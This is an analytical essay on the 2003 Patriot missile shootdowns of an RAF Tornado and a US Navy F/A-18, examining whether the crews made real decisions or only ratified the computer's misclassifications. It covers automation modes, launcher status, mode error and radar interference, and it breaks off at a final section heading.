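# The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003: did the operators decide, or approve what the machine had decided?

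## How a Patriot battery decided to fire in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. In each case the Patriot computers had reported an enemy missile where there was none, and soldiers at the controls had the means to stop the shot. The question is whether those soldiers decided to fire or only approved what the machine had decided.

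Patriot is a truck-mounted air defense system. The Army first fielded it in January 1984, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for the Army from the late 1970s. From 1988 the Army upgraded it to give it a limited ability to intercept tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range missiles that follow a high arc. By 2003 these were its main target. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), a public field manual for Patriot officers, describes the equipment in detail. The Army issued a newer edition in May 2002, according to the GlobalSecurity.org index *Army Field Manuals*, so some procedures may have changed before the war.

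### The equipment and the people

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a van that the Army calls the Engagement Control Station. The radar has no crew. Its flat antenna steers beams electronically, so one radar can search the sky, track objects, send identification queries and guide missiles. The launchers also have no crew during a fight and receive commands from the van over fiber-optic cable or radio.

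Two people control the engagement from the van, at consoles on either side of a status panel. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT course slides, describes their jobs based on a newspaper interview. The tactical control officer identifies a track, which is the system's record of one object its radar appears to be following, and decides whether to engage it. The tactical control assistant helps with the track and fires the missile.

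Several batteries answer to a battalion, which coordinates them from a nearly identical van, the Information and Coordination Central. According to an Army handbook chapter, *Patriot Air Defense System*, two people work there, the tactical director and an assistant. The battalion computer merges the tracks that the batteries send in and resolves conflicts when two sources identify a track differently. It also works out which battery should engage each target, though the U.S. Army excluded ballistic missiles from that function.

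Above the battalion, Hawley describes Patriot units as working under the operational control of the Air Force, whose controlling authority gives permission to engage. In 2003, the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's air defense units, while an air operations center in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, held tactical control of all air defense, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry.

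The U.S. Army described a practice of "management by exception", in which controllers let units fight within the rules without approving each shot, and stepped in to forbid particular engagements. It also told Patriot units to expect much tighter central control whenever friendly air forces dominated the sky, because fratricide (destroying one's own or allied forces by mistake) was then the greater worry. Both arrangements depended on communications, but a battery that lost its links could still fight alone. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a radio relay through a neighboring unit.

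### From radar detection to launch

The weapons control computer in the battery's van directs the radar beam by beam and opens a track when the radar detects an object. The crew can narrow or reshape the area the battery covers, drop a track, or stop the radar from transmitting. They watch the battle as symbols the computer draws over a map.

Next, the computer classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery. It does this by comparing the track's flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. The Ministry of Defence reported that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad in 2003 because they covered the many types available worldwide. An operator who doubts the classification can call up the track's data and flight history and can mark the track as friendly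 or hostile, but the U.S. Army listed no control for changing the classification.

A Patriot battery distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones largely through identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that an antenna on the radar sends and friendly aircraft answer automatically. Two of the system's five modes matter here: Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, which is unencrypted and which all Coalition aircraft used in Iraq. An encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. A battery also can't use a mode to recognize aircraft if it hasn't loaded the codes for that mode. An operator can repeat the query, or ask the battalion and, where the links work, radar aircraft for information.

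Classification also depended partly on IFF. The computer used the lack of a reply as one criterion for recognizing a hostile missile, and the Royal Air Force inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the computer from labelling it an anti-radiation missile. A crew that saw that label on the screen and then noted the missing reply was therefore counting part of the same evidence twice.

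The computer then compares all its tracks, works out which are hostile and threatening, and ranks them in the order the battery should engage them. According to Bertuccelli, the consoles show friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red, and the crew can add the points where a missile would meet its target. Some alerts sound an alarm until someone acknowledges them. At this stage the crew can accept the ranking or examine the tracks one at a time.

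Whether the operators may fire depends on the rules of engagement, the standing orders on the use of force. The console has three settings for these rules. Under "weapons free," a battery may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight," it may fire only at tracks it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold," it may fire only on a formal order or in self-defense.

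Even the strictest setting allowed self-defense, and in 2003 a separate self-defense rule let a battery fire at anti-radiation missiles on its own authority. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (Defense.gov, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found that those who shot down the Tornado had acted within the rules and in "perceived self-defense". When the computer changed a track's label from aircraft to anti-radiation missile, two people in a van gained the authority to order its destruction, which had until then belonged to the Air Force.

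To launch, an operator selects one shot, several shots with a set delay or two in quick succession, and presses the engage button. The computer chooses a launcher, sends it instructions for the missile's first turn and uses the radar to guide the missile. The crew can use an override to block automatic launches against a chosen target. "Cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also commands those missiles to destroy themselves. Aborting a missile in flight is the last chance for a person to correct a mistake, and it helps only if someone notices the mistake while the missile is still in the air.

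The whole process takes about 50 to 100 seconds, according to Bertuccelli's estimates: about 20 seconds for detection and warnings from other sensors, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify the track, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Only the verification step allows time for thought. These figures are rough, but they agree with the Ministry of Defence's estimate that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide.

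### Semi-automatic mode, automatic mode and launcher status

A switch on the console selects between semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, and automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The radar work, the labels and the ranking of threats are the same in both modes.

The U.S. Army told its officers to plan on using automatic mode against ballistic missiles, because operators had very little time to decide once the computer had classified a track as one. By Bertuccelli's figures, Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes and its Al Hussein for six to seven. A battery can use only the last part of that flight because it protects a limited area, and several missiles arriving together would leave less time for each. Hawley accepts this argument for mass missile attacks, which could overwhelm a crew that insisted on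 handling every target itself, but rejects it for the lower, more crowded airspace where aircraft fly, because the computer's labels are more often wrong there.

Both Hawley and the Army manual use a narrower phrase, automatic mode for tactical ballistic missiles. If a crew had set automatic firing for that class alone, the battery would fire without a button press at a track the computer labeled "ballistic missile", but would wait for one if the computer labeled the same track "aircraft".

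Launcher status is a separate control. A launcher is either in standby, when it cannot fire, or ready, which the manual calls "operate". With every launcher in standby, a battery can stay in automatic mode without shooting at anything. Commanders adopted this arrangement after the loss of the Tornado because they wanted a second look before each engagement. It is a cruder safeguard than semi-automatic mode, in which the operator picks a target and presses the engage button to fire. In automatic mode, moving a launcher to ready releases whatever shot the computer has lined up, and the person who gives that order may be thinking only about the launcher.

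### Approving a shot and deciding on one

Engineers call the crew's work in automatic mode supervisory control, in which a person watches an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for spacecraft so distant that radio delay made it impossible to steer them directly from the ground. *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), applied his ten-level scale of automation to air defense.

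| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the operator afterward |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the operator only on request |
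| 9 | Acts, and tells the operator only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator |

Semi-automatic mode is level 5 and automatic mode is level 6. Hawley and colleagues call switching from semi-automatic to automatic during a missile attack "trading control", meaning that the computer takes over a job from the operator. In shared control, the operator and the computer work on different parts of the job at the same time.

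Patriot fits level 6 of Sheridan's scale closely but not perfectly. Its self-destruct command lets the operator veto a shot after the computer has fired, and the scale has no level for that. Level 6 also assumes that the operator notices the proposed shot in time to stop it. If the crew first understands what is happening when the missile leaves the launcher, the system has in practice worked at level 7.

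In the British account, the crew chose to launch at the Tornado, which suggests level 5, although Bertuccelli noted that both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode. Hawley states that in the F/A-18 case the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which is level 6.

A level on this scale shows who has the final say, but not what that person knows or does beforehand, so two more terms are useful.

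Ratification is human approval of a machine's proposed action without a check that could have changed the outcome. Suppose a console in semi-automatic mode labels an object approaching the battery as an anti-radiation missile. The officer reads the label, sees no IFF reply, and orders the shot. Patriot would not have fired without that order, but nothing the officer did could have exposed a wrong label. Repeating the IFF query would hardly have helped, because a dead transponder would not answer the second query either.

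A substantive decision is a human choice in which the person had the information, time, skill and authority to choose otherwise, and used them. Faced with the same alert, another officer opens the flight history and sees an object descending toward a friendly airfield. The officer asks the battalion whether any aircraft are due there and holds fire until the answer comes. If the answer is no and the officer then fires, that is also a substantive decision, even if the answer later proves wrong, because the check could have changed the result.

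The distinction is harder to apply in automatic mode, where a crew approves a shot by doing nothing. An operator who studied the track and let the launch go ahead made a substantive decision, but one who was looking at another part of the screen made no decision. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside the van because in both the missile launched without anyone touching the controls.

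## The Tornado: a crew approves a wrong classification

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710, as it descended toward its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. Official papers give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich time. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* notice.

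The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, a 2007 House of Commons review. The board had to wait for a technical study of the jet's IFF equipment and had trouble getting American data in a format British systems could read.

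### The last minutes of the flight

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from a raid near Baghdad. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the crew ran their checks, noted that the IFF switches were set correctly, and began to descend. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) describes a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis about the accident, calls it a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives toward the runway.

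The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol for one appeared on the screen, heading directly for the battery. An IFF query got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which struck the jet at 17,938 feet; neither airman had tried to eject.

An earlier report, *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), gives a different label. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had traveled with another Patriot unit, heard from Army sources that the screen had shown a cruise missile. The board's version is safer to rely on because the board had the witness statements and the crew fired under a rule that applied to anti-radiation missiles.

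### The eight contributory factors

The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them. The first it listed was the classification criteria, which were broad enough to include a bomber diving toward a runway. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at Coalition ground systems during the war, and its air force never joined the fighting, as The Times reported. Nobody could be sure of that on the third day. But McCarthy argues that the crew could have narrowed the criteria by typing new values into the console if battalion headquarters had radioed them the values, which it did not do.

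The second factor was the self-defense rule, under which the wrong label was enough to permit a shot. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, singled out the rules when he presented the findings to Parliament, saying they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed (Caplin, 2004). According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, the battery was under "weapons tight". This setting required a hostile identification, but the computer's label supplied one, so the setting did not protect the Tornado.

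The board also faulted firing doctrine and training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, a habit that Hawley traces to the Army's confidence after the 1991 Gulf War. The board called this crew "fully trained", but it had practiced against generic threats and had not learned to recognize false alarms. A British coroner, Andrew Walker, judged the crew inadequately trained, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). Both descriptions can be true if the training standard was too low, as the US Army's own board of inquiry thought. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, quotes that board's criticism of "rote drills" and its view that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

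The fourth factor was that the battery was working alone. It had reached Kuwait only a month earlier, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, according to a Royal Air Force briefing reported in UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004). The crew could reach headquarters only through the radio relay, so they had little information beyond what their own radar showed. The board thought that with more information they would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The American report also said that the missing communications could have helped the crew overcome the computer's error, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*.

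The missing data link probably also explains why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF signal. A battalion normally sends these codes over the link. Without it, McCarthy writes, the crew would have had to get them from another source and type them in. The board concluded that the lack of codes made the accident more likely, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check on Mode 4, the encrypted mode. A Mode 1 query could have saved ZG710 if only Mode 4 had failed. But if the jet's whole transponder had lost power, as UPI reported, it would not have answered in either mode.

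A power failure was also, in the board's view, the most likely reason the jet did not answer IFF queries. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but they did not test the other modes. A British Rapier missile unit that routinely checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission, and some power failures did not trigger the cockpit warning. Soldiers in Riggs's unit had first heard that the dead airmen were to blame, and press reports said the airmen had failed to switch the IFF on. The board rejected the idea that the navigator had disabled it, by accident or on purpose.

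Several radar units following the raid also had a chance to notice the failure, since they reported afterward, according to UPI, that the Tornado's IFF had not worked while it was airborne. The crew flew home believing that it was working. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command later recommended that a controller query every aircraft after takeoff and confirm the reply, and that engineers modify the warning to cover every kind of failure.

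The seventh factor was the route. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but those procedures did not take into account the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. Procedures also existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew its IFF had failed. The coroner criticized the placing of a battery that worked alone so close to a busy flight path.

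Finally, the board found that the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading, but it did not explain how in the published summary. Main and Williams did not know that they had no IFF, so the instructions probably did not affect what they did that night, unless better ones would have led them to test the IFF in the air.

US Central Command officials put more weight on the aircraft, saying that its failed transponder had led to the misidentification, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label, but even without one, the Tornado would probably have landed safely if it had taken a different route or if narrower criteria had excluded it. Of the eight factors, only the firing doctrine and training bear directly on how the crew handled the label once it appeared. The others affected what the crew saw,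 what they were allowed to do about it, or how the Tornado came to be there.

### One minute or ten seconds

According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley, who had access to the classified American inquiry reports, wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds. The Cove gives a figure of three minutes from classification to the destruction of the jet, but names no source.

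These figures may measure different intervals. The British figure is the time available to the crew. The board also said the crew could have delayed firing, which implies they launched before that time ran out. Hawley does not say when the ten seconds began, so that figure could be the time the crew used, or the time left after some later step, such as the failed IFF query. It appears in a passage about how quickly crews must act against ballistic missiles, though the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. The three minutes would cover the whole event, including the flight of the Patriot missile.

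The jet's altitude allows a rough check of the British figure of one minute. If The Times is right about the starting height, ZG710 lost about 5,000 feet between the start of its descent, when the board says it was classified, and the impact. A three-minute descent would average about 1,700 feet a minute, which is ordinary for an airliner and slow for a combat landing. A rapid descent would have taken closer to one minute, and the Patriot missile's flight took up part of that time. On these numbers, the crew probably fired well under a minute after the classification. The Times also says that the jet was 16 miles from the battery, or "one minute's flying time", but that would mean a speed of 960 miles an hour, far above the speed of sound and too fast for a bomber coming in to land, so it does not support the British figure.

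How much blame the crew deserves depends partly on how much time they had. If they had a minute and used ten seconds of it, they gave up time in which they could have examined the track or waited, because they had been trained to engage early. If they had only ten seconds, they could do little more than read the symbol, note the missing IFF reply and press a button. More skill would then have helped little, and almost all the responsibility would lie with the people who had arranged for such a choice to be made in ten seconds.

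The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed, without outside help. But the board did not say how long this would have taken, and waiting looked dangerous from inside the van. If the missile had been real, each second of delay would have left less room for an intercept. With a minute to act, the crew could have waited for part of it and still fired in time, but not with only ten seconds.

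The crew could also have defended themselves without firing, by stopping the radar from transmitting so that the missile had no signal to follow. This would have left the troops they were protecting exposed to ballistic missiles, and it might not have stopped a missile already close to its target. The Ministry of Defence summary does not discuss this option.

### What the crew did at the console

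The public accounts don't establish whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "launched the missile", and Central Command that the crew "fired". Both phrases suggest that a person pressed the engage button, but officials might also use them for a crew that let an automatic launch go ahead. The Cove describes the crew tracking the object, querying it again and then engaging it with a single missile, which also sounds like a series of human actions.

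Other evidence suggests that the Patriots were in automatic mode. Bertuccelli noted a belief that both shootdowns happened in that mode. Hawley writes that the later order to put launchers on standby let the system "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that batteries had been using it before. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, expected investigators to look closely at automatic engagement. However, neither the British summary nor the press report of Central Command's findings mentions automatic engagement.

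Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". Flight International (2004) reported that the battery was "operating in autonomous mode, as its communications suite was still in transit". This means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the computer could fire without a person.

Both sets of evidence could be right. During the F/A-18 shootdown eleven days later, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If the battery in Kuwait had the same setting on 23 March, it would still have needed an operator to fire at a track labeled "anti-radiation missile". That would explain why some writers associate the shootdown with automatic mode while the official accounts describe a crew that launched. This is an inference that a published console record or witness statement could disprove.

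The sources also do not describe what the two operators did between the IFF query and the launch, including who pressed the button, whether the officer and the assistant discussed the track, and whether either of them opened its flight data.

### What could have contradicted the label

Several pieces of information pointed to a friendly aircraft. Some were within the crew's reach, but most were not.

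| Information | What it could have shown | Could the crew get it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 4 reply | The track was friendly | They relied on it, but the jet did not answer |
| Mode 1 reply | The track was friendly | No, because the battery lacked the codes |
| The track's speed and flight history | It moved like an aircraft | Yes, at the console, given a few seconds |
| The next part of its flight path | It no longer fitted the missile criteria | Yes, by waiting |
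| The other Tornado | The track was one of a friendly pair | Perhaps, if the radar was following both |
| The battalion's air picture | Friendly aircraft were returning | Only through the relay, and probably too late |
| Return routes to Ali Al Salem | A descent there was normal | Only from an earlier briefing |
| Intelligence on Iraq | Iraqi aircraft were not flying | Only from an earlier briefing |

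The flight data was the most accessible. Riggs describes a console tab called "track amplification data", which shows whether a target is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Even this data might not have exposed the mistake. The Tornado had met the computer's very broad criteria, so presumably at least one missile in the world could fly at that speed and height. An operator would have needed to know that Iraq was unlikely to have such a missile, and the crew's training had not covered that.

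The other Tornado is more puzzling. Its IFF was working, according to The Cove, and the board found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement. If the radar was following both jets, the screen may have shown a friendly aircraft close to the supposed missile, and an alert operator might have wondered why. But the published accounts do not say how far apart the jets were or whether both appeared on the screen.

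McCarthy thinks it unlikely that, after the alert, the crew could have got an answer from the battalion through the neighboring battery before the supposed missile arrived. But the battalion could have passed on return routes, Mode 1 codes and the state of the Iraqi air force by voice at any time in the preceding days. McCarthy faults the land command in Kuwait for failing to tell its air defense units how close friendly aircraft would be.

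### The case for a decision and the case for a ratification

The best defense of the crew is that they acted on what they knew. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at Kuwait, and their screen showed a weapon coming straight at them. They had perhaps a minute before it would kill them and destroy the radar that protected the troops nearby. Their only means of identification gave no sign that the target was friendly, and their orders allowed them to fire. Central Command's investigators found no negligence, and the Army neither charged nor disciplined anyone. The British board, whose service had lost the two airmen, agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

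The IFF query strengthens this defense. A reply would have stopped the shot, so the crew checked the label before approving it. If the Tornado's transponder had answered late, or the battery had missed an earlier reply, a new query could have saved the aircraft. Such failures were a real possibility because Mode 4 had already performed badly in exercises.

But the query was a weak check on this label, because the missing reply had already helped to produce it. The crew's other reasons for firing all came from the label: the belief that they were under attack, the need to hurry, and the authority to fire. The published record doesn't show the crew using any evidence independent of the label.

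The crew met only part of the definition of a substantive decision. They had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked most of the information and had no training in recognizing a false alarm. They may have had enough time, but if so, they did not use all of it. On the available evidence, they approved the computer's classification rather than making a substantive decision themselves.

Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed procedures and rules, which is compatible with the crew having approved a wrong classification. Those procedures told them to fire at an anti-radiation missile that did not answer an IFF query, so a crew could follow them without checking whether the object was a missile. The verdict that the crew only approved the classification would change given evidence that one of the operators had opened the track's flight data, considered it and still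 judged the object to be a missile, because that check could have led them to hold fire.

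## The Navy F/A-18: an order to get ready that fired the missiles

On 2 April 2003, an officer in a Patriot battalion's command post ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and it fired two interceptors at what its screens showed as an incoming Iraqi missile. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders had kept the launchers on standby to prevent another accident like the loss of the Tornado.

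### Between the two shootdowns

Automatic firing had already gone wrong about 12 hours before the Tornado was shot down, when a battery "auto engaged a spurious track", according to battle logs that Riggs quoted in a report excerpted by *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a post on Military.com. "Spurious" was the soldiers' word for a false track, one that matched no real object. The missile launched before the crew could override the computer.

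On 24 March, the day after the Tornado fell, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The Los Angeles Times reported that the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile, which disabled the Patriot radar and injured nobody. CBS News dates the incident to 25 March and reports that Riggs was at the battery, where people thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. Riggs had been traveling with Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which by his account shot down the F/A-18 nine days later. The same battery may have been involved both times, though it would have needed a new or repaired radar in between.

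Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to stop a launch. The Los Angeles Times and CBS News do not mention an empty van, so this detail comes from only one report. Officials told the Associated Press (2003) that the Tornado and F-16 incidents were "separate and distinct" and that both were under review.

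Pilots saw the incidents as a pattern. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes crews releasing radar decoys, swerving and calling radar aircraft for help when a Patriot locked on to them. Many thought Patriot was more dangerous than any Iraqi missile. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar had not known whose it was. Another F-16 pilot was less apologetic, and said the Army now had one less radar to target them with.

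After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before firing, according to Hawley. Putting launchers on standby gave them one, but readying the launchers again took time that the crews might not have. Some Iraqi missiles flew so briefly that a battery had to detect and engage them within about 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, which summarizes a history by the Army's air defense command. Bertuccelli estimated that the steps from detection to launch could already take that long. An officer who saw a missile symbol therefore had a strong reason to ready the launchers first and take the second look afterward.

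### The night of 2 April

Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a raid over south-central Iraq. Below them, Patriot batteries protected the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Riggs reported that intelligence officers had warned Echo's battalion before the war to expect missiles with chemical warheads in this area.

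US Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004, and the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the Information and Coordination Central, the battalion's command post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident" that they were seeing one hostile missile.

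Riggs had given a more detailed version ten months earlier, based on unnamed Army sources. He named the threatened battery as Echo. Its crew had seen many false tracks, but this one looked different because the symbol indicated that several batteries were following the missile, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. The command post's screen showed the missile and a second object that the computer had labeled unknown.

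Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer in the command post ordered Echo to ready its launchers. Two missiles launched before anyone in the van could open the track's flight data. White radioed that he had seen the missiles, then that they were tracking him. They followed him when he turned. Navy officials told his father that it was over within about four seconds, according to CBS News. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story from December 2004, gives less than ten seconds. The wreckage fell into a lake west of Karbala. The screens in Echo's van showed a destroyed ballistic missile, and the crew were euphoric.

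### Why readying the launchers fired them

The same order has different effects depending on the battery's mode:

| Setting for ballistic missiles | Launchers on standby | Launchers raised to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing can fire | The battery waits for an operator to press the engage button |
| Automatic | Nothing can fire, though the computer may have a shot lined up | The first available launcher fires unless an operator stops it |

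According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare to engage, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order was "tantamount to an order to engage". The director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot under pressure what it meant. Riggs's sources likewise told him that the order "cocked the gun" and started an automated launch.

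Human-factors researchers call this a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Standby made the mistake more likely because, with the launchers in standby, neither a battery in automatic mode nor one that waited for permission would fire. The difference appeared only when someone brought the launchers out of standby, and by then the computer needed no further permission.

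The safeguard also split the knowledge needed to use it between the tactical director and Echo's crew. The director had the authority to raise the launchers but, on Hawley's account, was not thinking about the mode. The crew could see their own console and presumably knew the mode, but the order came from higher command and their screen showed a missile about to hit them, so they may well have taken it as an order to fire. The launch would probably not have happened as it did if the director had added "but do not engage", or if a soldier in the van had asked whether to leave automatic mode first.

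The press accounts differ about what the command post ordered. The Washington Post, paraphrasing Central Command, reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The NBC story quotes Central Command's summary as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". That wording agrees with Hawley and Riggs, and a reporter who did not know about launcher status could easily have read it as an order to fire. Central Command also wrote that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", without specifying which ones. The violation may have been skipping the second look that standby was meant to allow.

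Commanders later barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art. An Army briefing on the war's lessons also recommended operating the systems manually, Government Executive reported in July 2003.

### What the radars were tracking

In all accounts, the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The accounts differ on whether the computer mislabeled White's jet or tracked an object that was not there.

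According to Central Command's summary, operators detected the jet and took it for a missile, which supports the explanation that it was wrongly labeled. In 2007, Hawley also described the F/A-18 as "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". Riggs's sources add some support. The command post's screen showed one missile and one unknown object while two jets were in the air, which is consistent with each symbol standing for one jet. The symbol for the unknown object, which was the other F/A-18, soon changed to a missile symbol. Before the invasion, Riggs had also watched a Raytheon employee run into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot at a missile symbol that turned out to be a Navy F-18.

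A jet flying home does not move like a ballistic missile, which is much faster and follows an arc. White had climbed after his raid and was heading for his ship, not diving as the Tornado had been. The computer finds a missile's launch and impact points by extending its arc in both directions, and a jet in steady flight should not produce an arc that ends at the battery. The Washington Post noted that the summary does not explain how operators mistook a plane's radar profile for that of a faster missile.

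In 2017 Hawley gave a different account that avoids this difficulty. The computer was following a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Echo fired at an empty point in the sky. Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its seeker as it approaches its target, and this one searched for a ballistic missile and detected White's jet nearby. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

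There is good evidence that false tracks were common. An Army report quoted by CBS News refers to spurious ballistic missiles at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". According to the Arms Control Association, the Army air defense command's own history shows that the command blamed "cluttered cyberspace", meaning interference among the many radars and radios in a fast-moving battle, and accepted that this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter. That is a weaker claim than Hawley's, but Hawley had read the classified inquiry reports.

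His account also depends on which interceptor Echo fired. The seeker he describes belongs to the PAC-3, but Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that older Patriot missiles made most of the successful intercepts in the war. The PAC-3 destroyed two of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots shot down. On that basis alone, a PAC-3 launch is less likely, but this hardly rules it out, and Hawley was well placed to know. White's report that the missiles followed his turns does not settle the matter, because a missile whose seeker found him only in the last few seconds would also have followed them.

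Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, proposed an explanation for why a false track was so close to a real aircraft, according to MIT Technology Review. Neighboring batteries were all sending out radar beams, and some may have picked up signals from others. The computers could then have generated false targets and matched them with real aircraft in the area.

The physics is simple. A radar finds the distance to an object by timing an echo:

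distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Each microsecond (a millionth of a second) of delay therefore adds about 150 meters to the calculated distance. If a battery receives a neighbor's pulse after it has bounced off a jet and mistakes it for an echo of its own, it will measure the wrong delay. An error of 100 microseconds would move the jet's calculated position 15 kilometers along the beam. With the beam pointing 20 degrees above the horizon, the computer would put the jet about 5 kilometers too high or too low. If the error changed by seven microseconds every second, the jet would seem to move along the beam at about a kilometer per second, or three times the speed of sound, even if it were barely moving in that direction. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a timing fault could make a slow aircraft appear to move as fast as a missile.

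John Pike, who runs the website GlobalSecurity.org, gave Riggs a related explanation after finding an internal Army briefing online. "Every radar was reporting a separate track", Pike said, and enough conflicting data confused the computer. In this explanation, the error would have come from merging several radars' reports of the same aircraft, and could have occurred without any radar receiving another's signal.

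Postol's theory fits what soldiers told Riggs, that they had never seen ghost missiles until they reached Kuwait, where many Patriot batteries were operating. It would also explain why both false tracks and mislabeled aircraft appeared on the same screens, since a false return matched to a real jet would look like either. But Postol was an outsider and did not have the radar data from that night. A direct test would have been to switch off one battery's radar and see whether the false tracks disappeared from a neighboring battery's screen. Riggs does not report anyone trying this, and the Raytheon trainer with his unit could not reproduce the false tracks.

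Interference is the most likely starting point because it explains the missile-like path, which a simple labeling error does not. It is still unclear whether the resulting track was separate from White's jet or a distorted image of it. The data that could have settled this may not exist because, according to Riggs, none of the electronic recorders in Echo's battalion were working.

### Whether anyone decided to fire

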